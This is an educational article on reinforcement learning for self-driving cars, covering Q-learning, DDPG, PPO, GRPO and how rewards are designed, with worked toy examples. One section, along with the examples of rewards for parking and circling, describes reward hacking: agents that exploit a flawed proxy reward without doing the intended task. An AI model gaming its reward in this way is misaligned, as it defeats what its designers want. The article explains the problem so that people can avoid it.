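# Reinforcement learning from rewards and penalties: teaching a car to stay on the road, and what happens when the reward is wrong

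## What reinforcement learning is: an agent, a road and a score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning, the study of software that improves through data or practice. In reinforcement learning, the software learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that grades the outcome, and adjusts itself to make higher numbers more likely. Nobody tells it which action would have been correct. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go, chess and the video game Dota 2 at a superhuman level, and they now also use it on robots and cars.

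Driving is a convenient example for learning about reinforcement learning. The method needs a formula that gives good driving a high score and bad driving a low one. Few people could write that formula, even though almost anyone can recognise bad driving from the passenger seat.

### Once round the loop

The learner is called the *agent*. For a car, the agent is the software that controls it, and everything outside that software is the *environment*, including the road, the weather, the other drivers, and even the car's own engine and tyres.

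Time advances in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes, partly because of that action, and the agent receives its next observation and a number called the *reward*. A *penalty* is a negative reward. This repeats until the drive ends.

The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that bears on what can happen next. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. A cyclist behind a parked van is part of the state, but the car's cameras won't show her. How much the missing information matters depends on the task. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car to follow a lane, giving the agent one forward camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. They judged that this observation was close enough to the state for that task. When a single observation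 leaves out too much, including a few earlier ones helps. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) gave a simulated car the last five frames from its sensors, which covered a quarter of a second of driving.

An *action* is whatever the designer lets the agent control. Kendall's group chose a steering angle and a target speed, while Kieto's software sets throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second. Physics determines how the car responds to these commands, but the designer has to choose the observations, actions and reward.

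### A car with three positions

A toy version is small enough to work out by hand. The car can be in the left, centre or right position on the road, or off the road, which ends the drive. It starts in the centre. At each step, it can steer left, go straight or steer right. Steering moves it one position to that side, so steering left from the left position takes it off the road. Going straight keeps it in the same position. The reward is +1 for each step that ends on the road and −10 for leaving the road. The agent observes the car's position, which is the whole state, so observation and state are the same here.

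One run of the task is called an *episode*, and the conditions that end it are its *termination* rule. In the toy task, an episode ends only when the car leaves the road. In the experiment by Kendall and colleagues, an episode ended when the safety driver took the wheel.

What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that

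G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where G is the return and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order. The toy car uses γ = 0.9, which is also the figure that Kendall and colleagues settled on for their real one. Here is a drive of five steps that ends badly:

| Step | From | Action | To | Reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre | go straight | centre | +1 | 1 | 1.000 |
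| 2 | centre | steer left | left | +1 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 3 | left | go straight | left | +1 | 0.81 | 0.810 |
| 4 | left | go straight | left | +1 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 5 | left | steer left | off the road | −10 | 0.6561 | −6.561 |

The return is 3.439 − 6.561 = −3.122. Without discounting it would be 4 − 10 = −6.

Without discounting, a car that never leaves the road collects +1 for ever, so its return is infinite and there is no way to compare two drivers who both stay on. With γ = 0.9, the same endless drive has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Changing γ also changes the task, even if every reward stays the same, because it affects what counts as a good drive. With γ = 0.9, a car that leaves the road at step k has a return of 10 − 20 × 0.9^(k−1), which is negative up to the seventh step and positive from the eighth. With γ = 1, the car would need ten good steps to cancel the penalty.

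A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The toy car's policy needs only three entries, one action for each position on the road. For a realistic car, the policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers (Kieto's has about 1.4 million). Learning means changing those numbers. A policy may also be partly random, giving each action a probability.

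The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. For the toy car one can calculate it exactly:

| Policy | Value of left | Value of centre | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always steer left | −10 | −8 | −6.2 |
| Choose at random, one third each | −5.05 | −2.90 | −5.05 |

The last row shows how value differs from reward. A step that ends at the edge gets a reward of +1, the same as a step that ends in the centre. But for a driver who steers at random, the edge has a value about two points lower, because one of the three next actions leaves the road. Actions also have values. In the left position, steering left has a value of −10, while going straight on this and every later step has a value of 10. An agent starts without these values, and learning algorithms estimate them from experience.

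This set-up is called a *Markov decision process*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution I over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, and its value J(π) is the expected return, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from zero. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes J(π). For the toy car, S has four members, A has three, T is deterministic, I always gives the centre as the starting state, and no action earns any reward once the car is off the road.

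Other fields use different names for the same quantities, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Control engineers minimise a "cost", which is the reward with its sign reversed, and utility theorists say "utility" instead of "return".

### Learning from a score or from a driver

A car can also learn by copying a person, so nobody has to write a reward. This is called *imitation learning*. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers record what an expert saw and did, then fit a policy that produces the same actions from the same observations. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of driving systems, the resulting behaviour is often safer and easier to interpret than behaviour learned by trial and error.

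A policy can learn to drive well by copying. Kieto trained one on about 3.3 hours of demonstrations by a simulator's built-in autopilot, and it then drove for hours without a collision, including on routes it had not trained on. However, there was no other traffic, and the author observed this in his own runs, without a controlled benchmark.

The copy runs into trouble when it drifts away from what the expert did. Suppose a careful person drives the toy car and never leaves the centre. Every recorded example then shows the car going straight from the centre. The copy drives perfectly until a small error puts it in the left position, where it has no example to follow and is as likely to steer left as to do anything else. An agent that learned from reward would have been in the left position many times during training, steered left from it, and received the −10 penalty.

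Kieto gives the standard bound on how errors accumulate. If the copy errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert visited, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount proportional to T²ε. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the extra penalty. At twenty decisions a second, one minute of driving is 1,200 steps. The bound is a worst case rather than a forecast, as Kieto's own car demonstrates, but it explains why a low error on recorded data is weak evidence that a policy can drive. The mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the copy meets is called *covariate shift*. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that demonstrators are inconsistent and sometimes slow to react, so even a flawless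 copy would reproduce their faults.

A reward helps most with rare dangers. Human drivers seldom crash, so recordings of their driving contain few near misses, and nothing in them explicitly marks collisions as bad. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, used over 100,000 miles of urban driving data and combined copying human drivers with a simple reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road's edge. On the hardest scenarios, the combination failed 38% less often than copying alone and 40% less often than reward alone. The policy trained only on the reward also swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

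That study left open how much human data is needed alongside a reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, placed policies in recorded human traffic and counted the collisions for which the policy was at fault. A policy trained only to copy human driving was at fault in 12.5% of scenarios when it learned from 30 minutes of data, and in 1.6% when it learned from 52 days. A policy trained only on reward, +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, was at fault in 2.1%. It had practised for the equivalent of about 63 years in simulation against copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. Adding 30 minutes of human data to the same reward reduced at-fault collisions to 0.7% of scenarios, although the car then left the road somewhat more often (1.4% of scenarios against 0.6%).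 The recorded cars do not react to the policy being tested, so these figures are not collision rates for real streets. They do suggest that reward can replace most of the human data, but that a small amount is still worth including.

Learning from reward has two drawbacks. The agent has to make mistakes to learn from them, which is one reason so much of this work happens in simulators, and somebody has to write the reward.

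### What people want and what the agent receives

A reward is a training signal that determines which changes to the policy persist. After training, engineers can freeze the policy and put it in a car, which will then drive without receiving any reward. The training procedure never compares the reward with the designer's purpose. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward while doing worse at what people wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it often reflects an agent optimising its objective exactly as specified.

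The *intended task* is what the people who set it want done, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. For a car, that might be taking its passengers to their destination safely, legally and without making them sick. The *true reward* is a formula that stands for the intended task in an experiment, so that researchers can score the agent on it. The *proxy reward* is the reward the agent receives in training. Some authors treat the intended task and the true reward as the same thing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the true objective as what developers actually want and says that nobody observes it. In an experiment, however, the true reward has to be something a computer can calculate, so it is also a stand-in for the intended task and may not capture all of it.

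The toy car already has such a gap. Consider a policy that steers left from the centre and right from the left position, so that the car weaves back and forth for ever. Every step ends on the road, and the return is 10, the same as for a car that holds the centre. In fact 21 of the 27 possible fixed policies, those that pick one action for each position, score exactly 10 from the starting position. Now let an experimenter define a true reward that also takes off half a point for each change of position. The weaving car drops to 5 and the steady one stays at 10. The proxy cannot separate them, and an agent trained on it may end up with either. (Nor does the proxy ask for any progress: a car that could also park would earn the full 10 without going anywhere.)

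It is worse for a proxy to reverse the order of two plans than to tie them in this way. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that has three rooms to clean, with a true reward of one point per room. If the proxy counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0. The true scores are 1 and 2, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, it cannot reverse the order of any two plans. A proxy can therefore be incomplete without causing a reversal. It needs to rank behaviours in the right order, and the survey defines *reward misspecification* as a proxy's failure to preserve the order of preference that the true objective implies.

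For driving, the right order is hard to write down. Cornelisse and colleagues use a reward that looks reasonable, but they note that an agent trained to reach its destination safely may learn to do so in reverse, or on the wrong side of the road, if the reward does not rule that out. Knox and colleagues list what a fuller formula would need to include: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the comfort of passengers, and the effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. Someone must measure each of these and combine them into one number. The weights will depend on whose interests count, and these interests differ between a taxi company and a regulator, or between one city and another. Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure how well a formula fits those interests. Their impression was that designers mostly judge a formula by training an agent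 and watching what it does.

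## How trial and error turns rewards into steering

The toy car starts training with no information about which actions are good. A learning algorithm has to work that out from the rewards alone, which are +1 for each step that ends on the road and −10 for leaving it. The easiest algorithm to follow by hand is *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after every step.

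### Nine numbers in a table

The toy car has three positions and three actions, so the table has nine entries. All of them start at 0. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes the entry for that state and action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here max Q(s′, b) is the highest entry for the new state across all actions b, or 0 if the drive has ended. The new evidence, in the bracket, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards that evidence, so with α = 0.5 it moves halfway.

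Steering right from the right position always ends the drive with −10, so its entry goes from 0 to −5, then to −7.5. Going straight from the centre earns +1 and leads back to the centre. The first update for going straight gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5. The second gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.975, as long as no other action from the centre has a higher estimate by then.

| Updates of the entry | Steer right from the right position | Go straight from the centre |
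|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −7.5 | 0.975 |
| 3 | −8.75 | 1.426 |
| 10 | −9.99 | 4.01 |
| 50 | −10.00 | 9.23 |
| Limit | −10 | 10 |

The car learns the penalty much faster than the reward for staying on the road. Each update halves the penalty estimate's distance from −10, because the evidence is the same every time. The estimate for going straight moves only 5% of the way to 10 with each update, because the evidence for it includes the table's own low estimate of what comes next.

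The difference between the new evidence and the old entry is the *temporal-difference error*, r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a). Each update adds α times this error to the entry. For the right edge, the errors are −10, −5, −2.5 and so on. Learning stops when the errors reach zero.

In the finished table, the two entries for steering off the road are −10 and the other seven are 10. To drive, the agent picks an action with the highest entry for its current position. Because the reward is the same at the centre and the edges, the table doesn't favour the centre.

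### Trying the other actions

An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate can get stuck. Suppose the toy car goes straight on its first step. The entry for going straight from the centre rises to 0.5, the other two entries for the centre stay at 0, and the car goes straight from then on. This does no harm in the toy task. But if every step that ended in the left position earned a reward of +2, the best policy would be to move there and stay, for a return of 20, and this agent would never learn that policy.

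Taking the best-looking action is *exploitation*, and trying others to learn about them is *exploration*. A Q-learning agent usually combines the two by picking a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. With ε = 0.3, these random choices steer a toy car at the edge off the road on one step in ten, even after it has learned that this is a mistake.

The agent has to explore to get the table right. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the true values of the best policy with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. The rewards must also be bounded, and the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). A constant rate of 0.5 breaks the last condition. The toy car's estimates still converge because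 nothing in its world is random, but on a road with gusts of wind they would keep fluctuating.

### How far back a penalty travels

In the five-step drive from the previous section, the car steered left at step 2, went straight twice, and steered left off the road at step 5. It received the −10 penalty at step 5, but earlier actions had brought it to the edge. The *credit-assignment problem* is deciding how much of a reward or penalty to assign to each earlier action.

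A crude answer is to grade each action by the return that followed it. The five actions then get −3.12, −4.58, −6.20, −8.00 and −10. Going straight at step 4 scores −8, although it was not a mistake. Averaging over many drives corrects this, because going straight from the left position is often followed by a better return. However, this averaging requires a lot of driving.

Q-learning assigns the whole −10 penalty to the last action. The next time the car moves from the centre to the left position, the update uses the value of the best action available there, and a safe one exists. So the penalty lowers the value of earlier actions only if they lead to a position with no safe action.

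Suppose ice covers the right position, and the car slides off from there whatever it does. The first time the car steers right from the centre, it earns +1 and the estimate for that action rises to 0.5. Then it slides off, and one of the three entries for the icy position falls to −5. The other two are still 0, so the best available value is still 0, and the estimate for steering right from the centre rises to 0.75 and then 0.875 on the next two visits. By then the car has tried all three actions on the ice, and all three entries are −5. On the fourth visit the estimate drops to −1.31, and with more experience it approaches 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. The penalty has now spread back one position, and it goes no further because the car can still go straight from the centre.

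A penalty can also spread back through the agent's own mistakes. Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, meaning that it can update its values using actions the agent doesn't take. *On-policy* methods, as Singh and colleagues explain, use only the experience of the policy being followed, so exploratory slips affect the values. In the original toy car example without ice, with ε = 0.3, an on-policy method that learns to steer back from the edges ends up with a value of 7.12 for the centre and 5.53 for either edge, because the car at the edge sometimes slips off. Going straight from the centre is then worth 7.41 and steering right only 5.97, so the agent learns to keep to the centre even though it gets no extra reward for being there.

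On a real road the delay is longer than one or two steps. The simulated cars of Cornelisse and colleagues act ten times a second, so a collision three seconds away is 30 steps off. With their discount factor of 0.99, the penalty keeps 74% of its weight. With the toy car's 0.9 it would keep only 4%, and the agent would have little reason to brake early. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL*, a study of simulated city driving, that frequent rewards make credit assignment easier. Such rewards also cause problems of their own.

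### From a table to a network

A table works for three positions but not for camera images. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has nearly 30,000 digits. The car would practically never see the same image twice, so almost no entry in the table would get a second update.

A neural network calculates the estimate from the observation instead of looking it up in a table. Correcting the estimate for one image also changes the estimates for similar images, which lets the agent handle a bend it has never seen. But the correction can also make estimates for other images less accurate. Watkins and Dayan proved convergence only for tables, and they note that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations.

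A *deep Q-network* (DQN) replaces the table with a network that gives one value per action. It still needs a list of actions to compare, but a steering wheel turns continuously. Dividing the steering range into fixed settings gives it one, but the list grows quickly with the number of controls. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, where even three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. A car has fewer controls, so 21 settings for steering and 21 for the pedals make a manageable 441 actions. Cornelisse and colleagues also use a fixed list, but Kendall and colleagues found in simulation that discrete actions made the driving jerky.

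### An actor and a critic

Lillicrap and colleagues avoided the list by training two networks. The *actor*, written μ, is the policy, which takes an observation and outputs a steering angle and pedal positions. The *critic*, written Q, estimates the value of an action in a given situation. Kendall's group used this algorithm, called *deep deterministic policy gradients* (DDPG), on their real car.

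The critic learns much as the table did. For each recorded step, the algorithm calculates a target

y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′))

and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. The actor's choice μ′(s′) takes the place of the search for the best next action. If the reward is 1, the estimate for the next step is 6 and γ is 0.9, the target is 6.4. A critic that had estimated 5.4 has a temporal-difference error of 1, and the update moves its estimate up.

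The algorithm improves the actor without being given the correct steering angle. It calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly. If the critic's estimate is 6.0 for steering two degrees to the left and 6.1 for three degrees, the update changes the actor so that it steers a little further left in similar situations. In symbols, the direction of the update is the average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇_θμ(s), where θ stands for the actor's adjustable numbers. The first factor is the effect of the action on the estimated value, and the second is the effect of those numbers on the action.

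The primes in Q′ and μ′ mark slow-moving copies of the two networks. If the critic supplied its own targets, each correction would also shift the targets, and the estimates could diverge. The copies therefore move only 0.1% of the way towards the current networks after each update. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor in many of their tasks without these copies.

The algorithm also stores the last million steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on small batches drawn from it at random. Consecutive moments of a drive look much alike, so a network trained on them in order would adapt to the current stretch of road and get worse at the rest. The algorithm can also use each stored step many times. Watkins and Dayan had already noted in 1992 that an agent could reuse remembered experience, but that this would bias it towards the sample it happened to collect.

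A deterministic actor always outputs the same action for the same observation, so it can't explore on its own. DDPG adds random noise to the actor's output during training and removes it for testing. Independent noise at every step would mostly cancel out in a heavy vehicle, so DDPG uses noise that drifts, pushing the steering one way for a while and then the other. According to Kendall and colleagues, the strength of the noise on a real road is a compromise between covering more situations and keeping the safety driver comfortable.

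A single algorithm, DDPG, learned smooth control in more than 20 simulated tasks, but it was not dependable. In the racing game TORCS, it received a reward for speed along the track and a penalty of −1 for collisions. With the same settings, some training runs produced a car that could complete a circuit, while others never produced sensible driving. Over five runs with simple numerical observations, the best score was 1,840 and the average was −393.

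The critic tends to overestimate how good actions are. The actor moves towards whatever action the critic scores highest, including actions that score high only by mistake. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes two successors that address this weakness. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates, and updates the actor less often than the critics. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses the lower of two estimates, and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, which helps exploration.

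### Making good actions more likely

Another approach, called *policy gradient*, uses a policy that gives each action a probability. The agent chooses actions at random according to those probabilities, and each update makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. An action's *advantage* measures how much better than expected it was, and equals the value of the action minus the value of the state.

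When the toy car is in the left position and its policy still chooses at random, the value of the state is −5.05, as calculated in the previous section. The table below gives the value and advantage of each of the three actions, and its probability after one average update. We assume that the policy stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the standard exponential formula (softmax), and that the step size is 0.1.

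| Action from the left position | Value | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left, off the road | −10.00 | −4.95 | 33.3% | 28.1% |
| Go straight | −3.55 | +1.51 | 33.3% | 34.8% |
| Steer right, to the centre | −1.61 | +3.44 | 33.3% | 37.1% |

Going straight has a negative value, but it becomes more likely because that value is higher than the average for the driver's current behavior. Repeated updates push the probability of leaving the road towards zero.

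In general the update follows the average of ∇_θ log π(a|s) · Â, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action and Â is an estimate of the advantage. The estimate comes from experience, usually with the help of a critic that predicts the value of each state. A common formula adds up temporal-difference errors δ from the action onwards, Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where λ is an extra factor between 0 and 1. A low λ makes the estimate depend more on the critic, which may be wrong, while a high λ gives more weight to the rewards that actually followed, which also reflect luck and later actions. Cornelisse and colleagues use λ = 0.95 with γ = 0.99, so a temporal-difference error three seconds after an action has a weight of about 16% in that action's advantage estimate.

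Plain policy gradients waste data. The formula is exact only for actions drawn from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so strictly speaking the agent should then discard its experience and drive again. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that several updates on the same data often wreck the policy by changing it too much.

### Limiting the size of each change

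Their solution, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), reuses each batch of experience for a few updates but takes away the incentive for large changes. It starts from the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

which compares the policy being trained with the one that collected the data. If an action had a probability of 20% and now has 30%, ρ is 1.5. For each step in the batch, PPO then tries to increase

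min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the given range is replaced by the nearest end of the range. This ε has nothing to do with the exploration probability. Schulman and colleagues suggest a value of 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the ratio is 1.5 and the advantage is +2. The first term is 3, the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the smaller of the two is 2.4. Raising the ratio to 1.6 or to 5 would still give 2.4, so this step offers nothing for a further increase. The rule is not symmetrical, as the other cases show:

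| Ratio ρ | Advantage Â | Unclipped ρÂ | Clipped | The smaller counts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No gain from making a good action still more likely |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Full incentive to restore a good action |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No gain from making a bad action still rarer |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Full incentive to undo the increase in a bad action |

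Clipping therefore stops pushing a change further once it has gone far enough in the direction that improves the objective, but it does not weaken the correction when a change goes in the wrong direction.

Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, running each three times. They scaled the scores so that on each task a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without a limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than acting at random, largely because of a very bad result on one task. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average of 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3, so having a limit mattered more than its exact value.

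The limit is soft because all actions share the same network, and updates for other steps can still push a ratio outside the range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, stresses that clipping restricts the incentive, not the ratio itself, and does not guarantee safety.

A driving experiment by Jaeger and colleagues shows how much still depends on the settings. Roach, an earlier PPO driving agent, made 960 small updates on each batch of data. When the researchers raised its learning rate 25-fold and changed nothing else of substance, its driving score (the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction) fell from 22 to 2 out of 100. Standard settings from video games, with the higher learning rate but only 16 updates per batch, gave a score of 33 and cut the training time from 32 hours to 22.

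### What driving research uses now

Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80% used *model-free* methods, which learn from experience without building a model to predict how the environment will respond. All the algorithms above are model-free. PPO was the most common, which the review attributes to its stability and simplicity, though its popularity doesn't necessarily mean it performs best. In one comparison the review cites, on merging into traffic, trust region policy optimisation, an older and more complicated relative of PPO, had the highest success rate, at 92.9%.

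The choice of algorithm depends a good deal on how easy it is to collect new experience. DDPG and SAC keep old data and reuse it, which suits a real car, where every minute of driving needs a safety driver. PPO discards each batch after a few updates, so it needs a plentiful supply of new data, which fast simulators now provide. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how two of them, Gigaflow and GPUDrive, run many traffic scenes at once and train with PPO whenever enough new experience has accumulated. Both use self-play, so each scene yields many drives' worth of data. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a single policy controls up to 64 cars in each scene.

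Cornelisse and colleagues train the same way. Their cars gather about half a million steps of experience, then PPO goes through them once in 16 portions. This cycle repeats about 38,000 times over the 20 billion steps of training. Jaeger and colleagues also chose PPO because it converges stably and reaches high final performance, although they found that its response to larger batches depends on the reward.

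PPO can also improve a policy that first learned by copying. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with a large network that had learned from recorded driving to plan a path from camera images and instructions. They froze its vision and language parts and used PPO to train a small addition that corrects the planned path and speed. On long, difficult routes in CARLA, the driving score rose from 18 to 40, and the share of routes completed successfully from zero to a quarter. Training took about six days, with 100 million steps in 64 simulators.

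For large networks of this kind, a newer algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has overtaken PPO. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that most reinforcement learning applied after imitation now uses GRPO, largely because developers of language models do. GRPO samples several plans for the same scene and scores each one. A plan's advantage is how far its score lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If four plans score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. GRPO has no critic, and *FactorDrive* (2026), which uses a variant of GRPO for driving, notes that doing without this value network saves computation.

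But if all four plans score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene. Yang and colleagues note that this is common on routine roads, where a policy trained on human driving produces nearly identical plans. Scoring also can't improve a manoeuvre that the policy never samples. GRPO gives each whole plan a single score, which brings back the credit-assignment problem, because a late brake and the good lane change before it receive the same score. The survey suggests more local feedback around such moments. It still finds PPO the natural choice where a critic or a learned reward model is available.

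All these algorithms get their information about success from the reward. It is the r in the Q-learning update and in DDPG's target, it determines the advantages in PPO, and it is the score of each plan in GRPO. Designers can add other terms, such as a bonus for randomness or a penalty for straying from an imitated policy. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the signs in the toy car's reward, giving −1 for each step on the road and +10 for leaving it. Q-learning works as before. The value of steering right rises to +10 from the right position and settles at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 from the centre. The trained car drives off the road in two steps, which is the best possible policy for that reward, so a better algorithm would only learn it sooner.

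## Writing a reward for keeping a car on the road

The toy car's original reward, +1 for each step that ends on the road and −10 for leaving it, has its signs the right way round. It still fails as soon as the car can stop. A parked car is on the road at every step, so with γ = 0.9 parking has a value of 10. Now suppose that gusts of wind give a moving car a 2% chance per step of leaving the road. The value V of driving on then satisfies

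V = 0.98 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.02 × (−10)

which gives V = 0.78/0.118, or about 6.6. The agent does best to park. A larger penalty makes this worse: at −100, driving has a value of −8.6 and parking still has a value of 10. Even a perfectly safe driver would only tie with the parked car.

### Paying for movement

An obvious repair is to reward speed, giving +1 for a step at full speed and 0 for a parked step. Driving along the road still has a value of 6.6, and parking now has a value of 0. But if the road passes a wide, empty square where the car can't run off anything, the car can circle there at full speed forever, without the 2% risk of running off, and get the maximum value of 10.

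Rewarding progress along a route closes this loophole. The designer measures how much of the route remains before and after each step and sets the reward to the difference, so driving away from the destination loses as much reward as driving towards it gains. A circle of four steps might then earn +1, 0, −1 and 0, which adds up to zero. With γ = 0.9, endless circling has a value of only 0.55, because each gain comes before the matching loss and is discounted less. Without the penalty for going backwards, every lap would earn +1 again. Knox and colleagues illustrate this common loophole with an agent that circles to collect progress rewards and never reaches its goal.

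A designer could also give no reward until the car arrives. Aradi (2020), in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, compares this with rewarding every step. A single reward at the end leaves the agent free to find its own way of driving, but learning may be slow. Rewarding every step makes learning much faster, but it can keep the agent from finding a better solution than the one the designer had in mind. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (2020), a set of test situations built from recorded traffic, combines the two. For lane changes, it divides the distance to the target lane into ten pieces, adds 0.1 for each piece gained and subtracts 0.1 for each piece lost. It then adds 1 for success or subtracts 1 for failure. A completed lane change gets a total reward of 2, and one that fails after nine pieces gets −0.1.

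### Speed, position and heading

Most published rewards for road-keeping pay at every step. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive in a rally game from camera images and the car's speed. Their reward is

R = v(cos α − d)

where v is the car's speed, α the angle between its heading and the road, and d its distance from the middle of the road. The product v cos α is the speed along the road, so this part is a progress reward and pays nothing for a full circle.

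With an earlier reward that used only speed and angle, the car slid along the guard rail, which makes sense because the rail runs parallel to the road. On one track, the car hit something 9.2 times per kilometre with the earlier reward and 2.3 times with the distance term, while its average speed fell from 106 to 91 km/h. Neither formula penalises hits directly, but a hit slows the car, which lowers the reward.

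Jaritz and colleagues also tried two variants that use the road's width w. One replaces d with max(d − 0.5w, 0), so the distance penalty is zero until the car passes the edge. The other replaces d with 1/(1 + e^(−4(|d| − 0.5w))), which rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 around the edge.

City driving also requires a car to slow down and stop. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, used a reward with three parts. Knox and colleagues, who corresponded with the researchers, give its exact form:

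r = r_speed + 0.5 r_dist + 0.5 r_heading

- r_speed is 1 − |desired speed − actual speed|/40, in km/h. The desired speed is 40 on an open road and falls to 0 as the car approaches a red light or an obstacle.
- r_dist is minus the distance from the lane's centre, divided by 2 metres.
- r_heading is minus the heading error in degrees, divided by 10 (or by 25 in a turn), and never falls below −1.

The third formula comes from the team that built the CARLA simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, added up five changes since the previous step:

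r = 1000 Δ(progress in km) + 0.05 Δ(speed in km/h) − 0.00002 Δ(collision damage) − 2 Δ(overlap with the pavement) − 2 Δ(overlap with the opposite lane)

Each overlap is the share of the car's area that is on the wrong surface, from 0 to 1.

The table below applies all these formulas to a car travelling at a steady 30 km/h on an open road. The car is 1.8 metres wide, its lane is 4 metres wide, and a step lasts a tenth of a second. The table treats the lane as the whole road. It also assumes that d is in metres, because Jaritz and colleagues don't state the unit.

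| Reward | Centred and straight | 0.5 m off centre, 5° askew | 2.5 m off centre, straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| v cos α | 30.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| v(cos α − d) | 30.0 | 14.9 | −45.0 |
| Variant with a free margin | 30.0 | 29.9 | 15.0 |
| Smooth variant | 30.0 | 29.8 | 3.6 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.375 | −1, and the episode ends |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83, after a single charge of 1.56 |

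Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because multiplying a whole reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is best.

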